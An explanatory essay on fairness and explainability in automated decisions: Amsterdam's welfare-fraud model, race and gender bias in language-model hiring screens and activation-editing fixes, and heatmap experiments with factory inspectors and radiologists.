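1. Count the cases by group and label. Say there are 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label.
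2. Work out the counts that would occur if nationality and label were unrelated. Half of all 200 cases have the label, so each group would have 50 with it and 50 without.
3. Divide the second count by the first to get a weight. Western cases with the label get 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25, and non-Western ones get 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83. Among cases without the label, the weights are reversed.
4. Retrain the model so that a mistake on a case with weight 1.25 costs one and a half times as much as a mistake on a case with weight 0.83.

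Weighting the data removes the correlation between being non-Western and being labelled worth investigating, so inputs that are only proxies for nationality help the model less. Amsterdam's weights shifted the data in this direction. The city used nationality to set the weights, but the finished model did not need an applicant's nationality as an input.

This correction to the model did not rely on its readable curves. Outcome data by group had revealed the problem, and the same procedure would have worked on a model that nobody could interpret. Redrawing the curves by hand would have required someone to decide which of the 15 inputs were at fault.

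The city could also have set a separate threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B. With a threshold of 0.50 for everyone, the model flags 26.7% of blameless people in group A and 9.3% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 raises its rate to 26.9% and makes the shares of missed cases nearly equal too. But by Chouldechova's formula, the share of group B's flags that are correct falls from 68.5% to about 54%, while group A's stays at 73.1%. The gap in wrongful flags closes because the model flags more blameless people in group B, which helps nobody in group A.

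Amsterdam's reweighting seemed to work at first. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over the caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, so the difference between men and women remained. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between parents and people without children. Full-time parents had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the city had not included parenthood in its bias analysis.

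### The live pilot

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but started in April according to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants.

The accounts disagree about how well the model screened applications. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations, and that its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation concluded that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Having caseworkers and the model judge the same applications would have settled the disagreement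 about performance. The Pulitzer Center article describes such a double review at the launch, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which made a comparison impossible.

### Why the bias came back

The evidence suggests that the reversal did not happen because the reweighting went too far. The reweighted model had given Western and non-Western applicants nearly equal results on the earlier applications. The city had made no correction for sex, yet the bias against men also turned into a bias against women. Unless the change was due to chance, the two sets of applications must have differed, or people must have judged them differently.

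The labels are one possible cause. The city admitted that its label, "investigation-worthy", was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly applied it to some groups more often, the model would have learned to do the same. Reweighting cannot fix this, because it changes how much a wrong label counts without correcting it. Labels also affect how bias is measured. If an investigator is harsher on non-Dutch applicants, some who did nothing wrong will be recorded as correct flags, and the model will look fairer to them than it is. Experts re-examined the flags in the first test, while enforcement staff handled the pilot cases as part of their normal work, so the two groups may have applied different standards.

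The threshold explains the excess of flags better than it explains the reversal. More than half of the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the real population. Suppose that 7% is also the true share of cases worth investigating, and that those cases otherwise resemble the ones in training. An application with a score of 0.56 would then have about a 9% chance of deserving an investigation. For a flag to indicate the same likelihood as it did in training, the threshold would have to be about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, and notes that the city could easily have raised it. But a higher threshold would have changed the two groups' errors by different amounts, so the city would have had to test for bias again.

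The third candidate is how people were selected for the training data, which covered only those already chosen for investigation. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, warn that fairness guarantees can fail when the people in the training data differ from those the model is later used on. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied the case where past decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded. A bank, for example, has repayment records only for people it lent to. They proved that, under certain conditions, a model adjusted to be fair on such records will be unfair to the same group that the earlier decisions harmed. They found this effect in data on New York's stop-and-frisk policing.

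Amsterdam's results loosely fit Kallus and Zhou's theory, even though the bias changed direction between the original model and the corrected one. In the pilot, the corrected model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as had the caseworkers whose choices produced the training data. The fit is loose because Kallus and Zhou assume that the recorded outcomes are correct and use a different measure of fairness. Their result also concerns a group for which someone has adjusted the model, and the city never adjusted its model for sex.

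Chance could also plausibly explain the difference. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged a tenth of them. A 22% difference would then mean about 88 women and 72 men, and a gap that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The same percentage difference would be less likely to arise by chance if there were more wrong flags. This uncertainty may be why the city called its bias analysis inconclusive.

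The mismatch between the training data and real applicants probably explains most of the extra flags. The reversed bias has no settled explanation. To find one, the city would have had to investigate a random sample of applications, including ones that neither the model nor a caseworker had flagged, and have the same people judge all of them without knowing the model's scores.

### The decision to stop

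In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and could not be certain that the model would meet this requirement. He later told the council that it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The council agreed to the decision the following April. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

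Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model was free of discrimination. He and others on the project wanted about another year to test and refine it.

In March 2022, before the first test results, the Participation Council had asked the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's personal data this way. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He also objected that reweighting by nationality could hide unfairness to smaller groups. For example, if a model wrongly flags 10% of Dutch men, 20% of Dutch women, 20% of migrant men and 10% of migrant women, and the four groups are the same size,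 the rate is 15% for men, women, Dutch people and migrants alike. Testing sex and nationality separately would show no difference. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

Stopping the pilot returned the screening to caseworkers whom the city's own test had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected, as did Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant who asked why AI systems should meet a higher standard than people. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

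In a 2024 draft letter, the City of Amsterdam listed its precautions against bias in human decisions on benefits. A second employee checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city does not ask applicants about their religion or origin. None of these precautions would reveal whether caseworkers still wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

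## Removing race and gender bias from language models that screen job applicants

Amsterdam could remove age from Smart Check because age was a separate input, but a language model reads the whole text of a job application and can infer an applicant's race or sex from a name, a pronoun or a college. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models which looked fair in simple tests favoured some groups once the task came closer to real hiring. To correct this, they located race and gender directions in the models' activations and neutralised them while the models ran, without changing the training data or the weights.

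### Pairs of identical résumés

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them applications that differ only in the name. Karvonen and Marks did the same with language models. They took 111 résumés of IT workers, added names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. If a model accepts 60% of the résumés under Black-sounding names and 50% of the same résumés under White-sounding ones, the gap in acceptance rates is 10 percentage points.

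A paired test uses the same résumés for both groups, so neither is better qualified. This avoids the unequal base rates that made Amsterdam's results hard to judge. But the test shows only whether the name changes the model's answer, not whether the model picks people who would do the job well.

Two studies from 2023 found that a short instruction to ignore race and gender removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a two-sentence reminder of the law to a long statement on fair hiring. One instruction forbade discrimination in either direction and warned of legal consequences. In the simple test, the racial gap was about 2 points or less in all four open models they studied, which anyone can download and run.

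The simple test may have been too easy to reveal much bias, because the four models accepted between 86% and 95% of the candidates. When nearly everyone gets an interview, a name seldom changes the decision. If a model accepts 95% of candidates overall, the acceptance rates of two equal-sized groups cannot differ by more than 10 percentage points, however biased the model is.

### Company details and selective hiring

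Karvonen and Marks then kept the anti-bias instructions but added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model that more than 200 people had applied for ten interviews and that only the top 10% of candidates should get one.

When the prompt included details about Meta, the racial gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt also demanded only the top 10% of applicants. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that demand, so an earlier version replaced it. The largest gaps averaged 12 points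 across the four instructions and reached 15 points with a single instruction.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages praising diversity from the Meta careers text they used, but the gap stayed about the same size. It also favoured the same groups when they used details of General Motors and Palantir. They did not find the cause. Their prompts also differed from real hiring, since most had no detailed job description.

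Later work suggests how a model could pass one test and fail another. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) computed a direction for competence from sentences typical of experts and novices. Shifting the activations of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, along this direction raised the share of candidates it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and shifting them the other way cut it to 24.8%. The study also gave models questions from people who mentioned their income, race or gender. These details could change a model's position along the competence direction even when the reading level of its answers hardly changed, although the pattern varied between models. Such an association might affect decisions only when the task depends on it.

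Deleting names does not remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés about membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory), and they matched the two pairs roughly for region and academic standing. The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on résumés from Singapore that had no names but listed languages, volunteering and hobbies. The models could identify ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, inferring ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies and activities. They favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, so the preference for women in the American tests is not universal.

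### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. An employer might treat this text as an explanation and check it for signs of discrimination. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of the biased models for words about race and gender, then had GPT-4o review it. They found no mention of race or gender as a factor.

In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male candidates. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the name and pronoun. One of these candidates had about 20 years of military IT experience. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model described the experience as transferable and recommended an interview, but when the name was Todd Baker, it gave the same government background as a reason for rejection. Some of the 63 reversals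 may have been due to chance, but chance would favour both groups equally, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 10 points.

Both explanations are plausible but unfaithful, since neither mentions what changed the decision. Only the comparison between the two versions reveals it.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) nearly replicated the result, using the same résumé data with seven models that wrote out their reasoning. Most of the models favoured women and Black-sounding names by 3 to 5 points, and cited gender or race in fewer than a third of the decisions that changed. The gaps were smaller than the 6 to 12 points in the original study, which fits that study's finding that written reasoning can reduce the bias. Grok 4.1 Fast was more explicit than the others, mentioning one race-related factor in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

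Asking for reasons is not a dependable remedy, however. Tan and colleagues found that it made the disparities larger for some models.

### Moving activations to a midpoint

Because neither instructions nor written reasoning was reliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations. They used affine concept editing, which moves every activation to a neutral point along a concept direction. They computed the directions from short invented scenarios about people of different races and genders. The steps below are for race, and those for gender are the same.

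1. Run the model on the scenarios and average its activations for each group, separately at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, then scale the whole to a length of one. This gives the concept direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace every activation v with a new one, v′:

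v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction u. Suppose the two group averages lie at 3 and 1, so their midpoint, b, is 2. If an activation is at 2.8, the edit subtracts 0.8 times u, which moves it to 2. An activation at 1.1 also moves to 2, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the two candidates apart. The edit changes nothing at right angles to u.

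A simpler edit would set the position to zero. In the example, that would put every activation below both group averages, in a range where the model may rarely have operated. This edit worked for two of the open models, but the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers.

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed the part of a Gemma model's activations that represented race, and the model then rejected every job applicant. When they instead replaced that part with its average over all races, the hiring bias fell by 37.89%. They also reduced a Llama model's bias in university admissions, but could not reduce its bias in hiring.

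Karvonen and Marks applied their edit at every layer and to every piece of text. They took the directions from the invented scenarios rather than from résumés to see whether the correction would work on a different task.

### What the edit achieved and what it cost

The correction carried over to the realistic tests, where the remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. It also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the scenarios had signalled race by other means. This is the best evidence that the models were responding to race and not to some other difference between the colleges.

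Karvonen and Marks checked the models for damage by testing them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. The table shows each model's score and the share of candidates it accepted in the realistic test.

| Model | Exam score before | Exam score after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
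| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss was negligible for Mistral and Gemma-2 but reached 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma-3 model, whose acceptance rate also rose by 13.5 points after the edit. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the removal of bias, but this rise looks too large for that explanation. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the acceptance rate of White candidates to that of Black candidates would lift the overall rate by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add another 6. The edit probably made the model more likely to accept candidates in general. It is unknown whether its decisions became better or worse, because the study had no record of which candidates were suitable.

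The edit also does not erase everything the model represents about race or gender. At each layer, it sets the activations to a fixed position along one direction per attribute, so traces in other directions can survive. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested a different edit, which added a gender direction to the activations of the 2023 model Llama-2-7B. The edited model preferred words for the other gender in 92.6% of cases, but a newly trained classifier recovered the original gender from the edited activations 99.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. A change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone, and the model might still use what remains when given a new kind of prompt.

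### Biases that nobody suspects

Affine concept editing requires someone to name the attribute first. Karvonen and Marks corrected for race and gender, with two groups for each, and did not test for bias based on age or disability, or bias involving other racial groups. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) also warns that correcting one bias can make others worse.

To find unsuspected biases, Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read a sample of résumés and propose features that might sway a decision. Their program then added or removed each feature and checked whether the decisions changed. It found that the model QwQ-32B favored Spanish speakers by 4 points, although the job description did not ask for any language. In a test with biases the researchers had planted, the program found 85% of the hidden ones. The program can only test features that the language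 model proposes, and it detects biases without correcting them.

Another way is to look inside the model and judge which of its features should affect the answer. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this with a classifier that predicts from a short biography whether the person is a professor or a nurse. The biographies came from De-Arteaga and colleagues' *Bias in Bios* (2019), which had looked for words that still revealed gender after names and pronouns were deleted.

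Marks and colleagues trained the classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They used sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into features and found 67 that contributed to the classifier's answers. After reading the passages that activated each feature most strongly, they judged 55 features irrelevant to the job, such as those that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women, and switched them off. The table shows the results on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

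| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct in the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match a person's gender about half the time. The retraining used the same skewed biographies, but most of the gender features were switched off, so the classifier had to learn from the remaining features. It performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, which an employer with no male nurses in its records would not have.

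The method does not require anyone to name the unwanted signal beforehand or find labelled examples that break the pattern. In this experiment, though, the researchers had built the gender shortcut into the data, so they knew it was there. A reviewer who did not know about a subtler shortcut might miss it. The reviewer also needs features that a person can understand. When Marks and colleagues tried to inspect individual neurons instead, they could make sense of almost none of them and gave up.

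Work since 2024 has tried to make feature removal practical for larger models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used fewer features and much less computing time on the same kind of occupation task. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off features in Gemma-2-9B, which has more than a hundred times as many weights as Pythia-70M. This reduced stereotypes about race, gender and profession, and the model could still recognise the demographic associations of names. Choosing features by their effect on the output worked for professions but increased overall bias when the task concerned education.

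### Results on newer models

Hiring bias has changed from one generation of models to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings. The only 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. None of the later models significantly favoured White candidates or men. Most favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, and women, by up to 5.80. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

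These gaps are smaller than the 12 points in the 2025 study, but the prompts were simpler. They named the firm and the job without describing the company's culture or limiting selection to the top 10%. The 2025 results showed that a model with no gap under a simple prompt may develop one when the prompt changes.

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, tested two of the newest models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 572 CVs. The models rated each candidate on seven criteria, such as skills and experience, and a formula turned the ratings into a score. Gender, ethnicity and region of origin had no significant effect on the scores or rankings. But the results varied when the same CVs were run seven times. On average, a run left out 29.6% of the usual top five with GPT-6 Luna and 18.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Changing a candidate's apparent ethnicity or gender caused about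 as much movement, or less. This noise could easily hide a small bias, and an auditor who ran each CV only once could mistake the noise for bias.

The direction of the bias also depends on what the employer asks the model to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. Part of the difference came from wording, since the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used ones such as "empathetic". With identical wording, a male name, title and pronoun still raised the estimate in three of four models when the prompt told them to act as ordinary recruiters. One model could therefore favour women for interviews and men for pay. Karvonen and Marks tested their edit only on interview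 decisions, so its effect on salary estimates is unknown.

### Who can make the correction

Employers already use automated screening widely. Karvonen and Marks name LinkedIn and Indeed among the platforms that have adopted language models for recruitment. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's software. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true, and this evidence of use does not show that employers correct screening software by editing activations.

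Many employers could not make such an edit themselves. Affine concept editing and feature removal both require access to the model's activations, which a firm does not have when it uses GPT or Claude through a commercial service that returns only text. Feature removal also needs a sparse autoencoder trained for that particular model, which takes a lot of computing. Karvonen and Marks showed that the commercial models were biased but could apply their correction only to the open ones.

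An employer that buys a finished hiring tool may have even less access to the model's activations, because the tool's supplier may rent the model from another company. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes commercial tools at every stage of hiring, from writing the job advertisement to predicting who will leave. An employer that wants to make the edit itself can run an open model on its own computers, but it then has to give up the commercial models. Otherwise it has to ask whoever runs the model to make the edit.

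Testing for bias is easier, because a paired test needs only the model's answers. An employer can put its own job descriptions and instructions into the prompt, change the names on a set of résumés and run each version several times. If the employer finds a gap, it can rewrite the prompt and test again, but the result will hold only for prompts close to the one it tested.

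## The same heatmap experiment with factory inspectors and radiologists

People who cannot edit a model can still overrule it one case at a time. These decision corrections help only if people can tell the model's wrong outputs from its right ones, which an explanation might make easier. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested this by running the same experiment with factory workers at Siemens and radiologists in the United States. Three of the researchers had earlier run the Hitachi ABB chip study. Both groups inspected images with advice from an AI, and about half of each group also saw heatmaps. The heatmaps made both groups more accurate, but only the factory workers became better at catching the AI's mistakes.

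### One design in two workplaces

In the summer of 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, each judged photographs of 200 printed circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing or faulty component. The AI gave every photograph a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. They randomly assigned 22 workers to see only the score and 26 to see the score with a heatmap. All the workers had a picture of a faultless board for comparison and 35 minutes to finish, or about ten seconds per board.

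In early 2024, 113 radiologists did an online version with 50 chest X-rays, making 5,650 assessments in total. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lung lesion, an abnormal spot that may be cancer. Of the radiologists, 61 saw only the score, and the other 52 also saw a heatmap.

Most of the images showed nothing wrong, so someone who approved every board would have been right 86% of the time. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faultless images a person passes and the share of faulty images they catch. Approving every board scores 50% on this measure.

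| | Balanced accuracy | Defects or lesions caught | Correct AI predictions followed | Wrong AI predictions overruled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory AI alone | 95.6% | 92.9% | | |
| Workers, score only | 88.6% | 82.0% | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Workers, score and heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| X-ray AI alone | 82.2% | 71.4% | | |
| Radiologists, score only | 79.1% | 90.4% | 72.4% | 57.7% |
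| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 83.8% | 90.4% | 82.1% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). With or without heatmaps, workers took about five seconds per board and radiologists between ten and eleven seconds per X-ray.

Without heatmaps, both the inspectors and the radiologists did worse than the AI would have done alone. With heatmaps, they did slightly better than the AI, but the difference is too small to mean much. If the X-ray AI had caught one more of the seven lesions, its balanced accuracy would have risen by seven points, and it would have beaten the radiologists both with and without heatmaps. The radiologists also caught far more lesions than the AI did, but balanced accuracy only partly reflects this because it gives equal weight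 to false alarms.

### How the factory workers gained

The AI made five mistakes in each set of images, three false alarms and two misses, as Senoner and colleagues show in the supplement to their preprint. The overruling rates in the table are therefore based on five images per person. Workers who saw only the score failed to correct an average of 0.7 of the five mistakes, compared with 0.2 for those with heatmaps. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.007).

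However, catching the AI's mistakes accounts for only a small part of the workers' gain. Based on the percentages in the table, workers with heatmaps judged about ten more of the 200 boards correctly than workers without them, and only about half a board of that came from overruling more wrong predictions. The rest came from overruling fewer of the AI's 195 correct predictions, about three instead of about 13. Balanced accuracy gives a defective board about six times the weight of a good one, but even on that measure, overruling more wrong predictions can explain little more than one point of the 7.7-point gain.

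Some of the mistaken overrulings were serious. Workers without heatmaps approved, on average, more than four defective boards that the AI had correctly flagged. A heatmap marks the place to check, but an inspector who sees only a score of 70 doesn't know where to look, and may decide that the AI has made a mistake after finding nothing wrong in a few seconds.

Senoner and colleagues attribute the improvement to workers following correct predictions more often and overruling wrong ones more often. Both happened, but the first accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Even with heatmaps, the workers approved an average of almost two of the 26 defective boards that the AI had flagged. But they caught nearly all the defects the AI had missed, so overall they found about as many as the AI alone.

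### Where the radiologists' gain came from

The two groups of radiologists caught the same share of lesions, 90.4%, so the whole gain came from X-rays without lesions. Because balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the missing rate can be worked out from the table:

Score only: 2 × 79.1 − 90.4 = 67.8% of clear X-rays judged correctly

Score and heatmap: 2 × 83.8 − 90.4 = 77.2% of clear X-rays judged correctly

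Out of 43 clear X-rays, the average radiologist reported a lesion in about 14 with the score alone and about 10 with the heatmap. In a clinic, this would mean sending fewer healthy patients for a CT scan, but it would not mean that doctors found more cancers. Seven lesions are too few, though, to rule out a modest effect on detection in either direction.

The radiologists with heatmaps agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. They overruled 50.8% of its wrong predictions, while those who saw only the score overruled 57.7%. Senoner and colleagues had expected heatmaps to help people overrule wrong predictions. They report a statistical test of this for the factory workers but not for the radiologists, and the hypotheses they registered in advance covered only whether people would follow correct predictions.

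The radiologists made 565 judgements about wrong predictions, five each. A rough calculation suggests that if these were independent and heatmaps had no effect, a gap of seven points or more in either direction would appear about one time in ten. The experiment therefore does not establish that heatmaps made radiologists worse at catching the AI's mistakes. But the results are very hard to reconcile with an improvement as large as the factory workers' ten points. All 565 judgements also concern the same five X-rays, and the result might have been different with five other mistakes.

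Most of the mistakes the radiologists accepted were false alarms. With heatmaps, the average radiologist accepted about 2.5 of the AI's five mistakes but missed only 0.7 lesions in total, so at least 1.8 of the accepted mistakes were reports of lesions that did not exist. If the heatmaps did mislead the radiologists, the usual result would have been an unnecessary scan.

The gain in the factory is also more robust than the gain in radiology. Senoner and colleagues excluded eight of the 56 workers, mostly for running out of time, but with all 56 included the effect was 8.1 points. For the radiologists, they tried several exclusion rules, and under one of them the effect fell to 4.0 points, just short of statistical significance.

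### Why a circuit board is easier to check than a lung

When the heatmap shows a bright patch over a connector, a factory worker can compare that connector with the one in the reference picture. If the two match, the AI has probably reacted to dust or a change in the light. Radiologists have no such picture, because healthy chests differ from one another. They have to decide from experience whether a bright patch marks a lesion or an ordinary shadow, as they would without the heatmap.

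The two AIs also produced their heatmaps differently. The factory AI compared each photograph with pictures of faultless boards and gave low scores to those that differed. Its heatmap marked the parts that differed, so it showed the calculation almost directly. The X-ray AI was a neural network with 121 layers, and its heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a post hoc method that only estimates how strongly each region influenced the output.

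Senoner and colleagues also redrew the maps with two other methods for the eight X-rays in which the AI had reported a lesion. One method gave almost the same maps as Grad-CAM, with an average correlation of 0.92. The maps from the other, layer-wise relevance propagation, were less similar, at 0.63. A radiologist's impression of what the AI had detected could therefore depend partly on which method was used to draw the map.

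A third experiment suggests that the task mattered more than the workers' expertise. The researchers gave the circuit boards to 430 people recruited online with no experience of the work. This experiment included a group without AI, which the experiments with professionals lacked.

| Online participants | Balanced accuracy | Wrong AI predictions overruled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 72.4% | |
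| Score only | 81.4% | 65.8% |
| Score and heatmap | 87.6% | 79.1% |

Heatmaps helped these participants almost as much as they helped the Siemens workers, and they too became better at catching the AI's mistakes. Amateurs with a reference picture could therefore use a heatmap to find errors, while radiologists with an average of 13.5 years of experience apparently could not. The factory and X-ray experiments also differed in other ways, including the quality of the AI, so the reference picture is a likely but unproven explanation. The amateurs still scored well below the AI's own 95.6%, so a factory would have done better to let the AI decide alone.

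### Automation bias in mammography

Automation bias means following a machine's advice without checking it, even when the advice is wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical software. The X-ray experiment cannot separate this bias from radiologists' own errors, because all of the radiologists worked with the AI. One who agreed with a false alarm might have seen a lesion there anyway.

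Studies of mammography, the X-ray examination for breast cancer, have compared readings with and without wrong advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

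A study from July 2026 showed how wrong advice can change where people look. Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tracked the eyes of people reading a set of 60 mammograms. The AI missed a cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14 (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 39%, compared with 71% without AI. They also looked at those images fewer times and for less time. The researchers advise manufacturers to set their products to miss as few cancers as possible, because human readers may dismiss false alarms (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*).

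The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, accepted many of the AI's false alarms and caught most of the lesions it missed. They had to answer one direct question about each image, whether it showed a lung lesion, which may have made them search hard for one. A setting that suits mammography may therefore be wrong for another examination.

In 2026, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan compared AI advice with and without heatmaps, which neither Dratsch's study nor Taib's did. Their results look much more favourable than those from the chest X-rays. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the study. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, first alone, then with an AI's advice, and finally with the advice and a Grad-CAM heatmap. At least a month passed between readings.

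The advice was a category on a scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. In 30% of cases, the researchers secretly moved it up or down by one category. This gave each radiologist 60 altered cases, 30 with the advice before their own judgement and 30 with it after. When the advice came first, they followed the altered category in 65 of 180 decisions (36.1%), compared with 32 of 180 (17.8%) with heatmaps.

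The study shows that this group followed bad advice less often in the last round, but the heatmaps may not be the reason. Everyone used the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice and working through a full round with an AI whose advice was wrong in nearly a third of cases. A month's break may make people forget individual images, but not necessarily that the AI was unreliable. Giving half the radiologists the heatmaps in the second round could have separated the effect of the heatmaps from that of practice.

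The 180 decisions also came from only six people. The improvement amounts to 33 decisions, or between five and six per radiologist on average, so a change of habit in one or two of them could account for much of it. The least experienced radiologists improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0%, but that group had only two members. Pesapane and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons. They also note that half the mammograms showed cancer and that the AI's error rate was far higher than in a real clinic, so the percentages do not show how common automation bias is in practice.

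Another difficulty is that the researchers invented the errors. Grad-CAM draws its heatmap from the network's calculation, which does not change when someone changes the category on the screen. Unless the researchers also altered the heatmaps, a radiologist could have seen the network's original assessment in the heatmap next to a category that contradicted it. For example, if the network found a mass highly suspicious and the researchers lowered the category, a bright patch over the mass would have warned the radiologist that the category was too low. AuntMinnieEurope does not say whether the researchers altered the heatmaps.

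When an AI makes a real mistake, its heatmap comes from the same mistaken calculation as its advice. If it mistakes a harmless lymph node for a tumour, the heatmap will highlight the node and agree with the advice. In the chest X-ray experiment, heatmaps did not help radiologists catch real mistakes of this kind. Because that experiment used real mistakes and assigned its 113 radiologists to groups at random, it is better evidence of how heatmaps affect the detection of errors.

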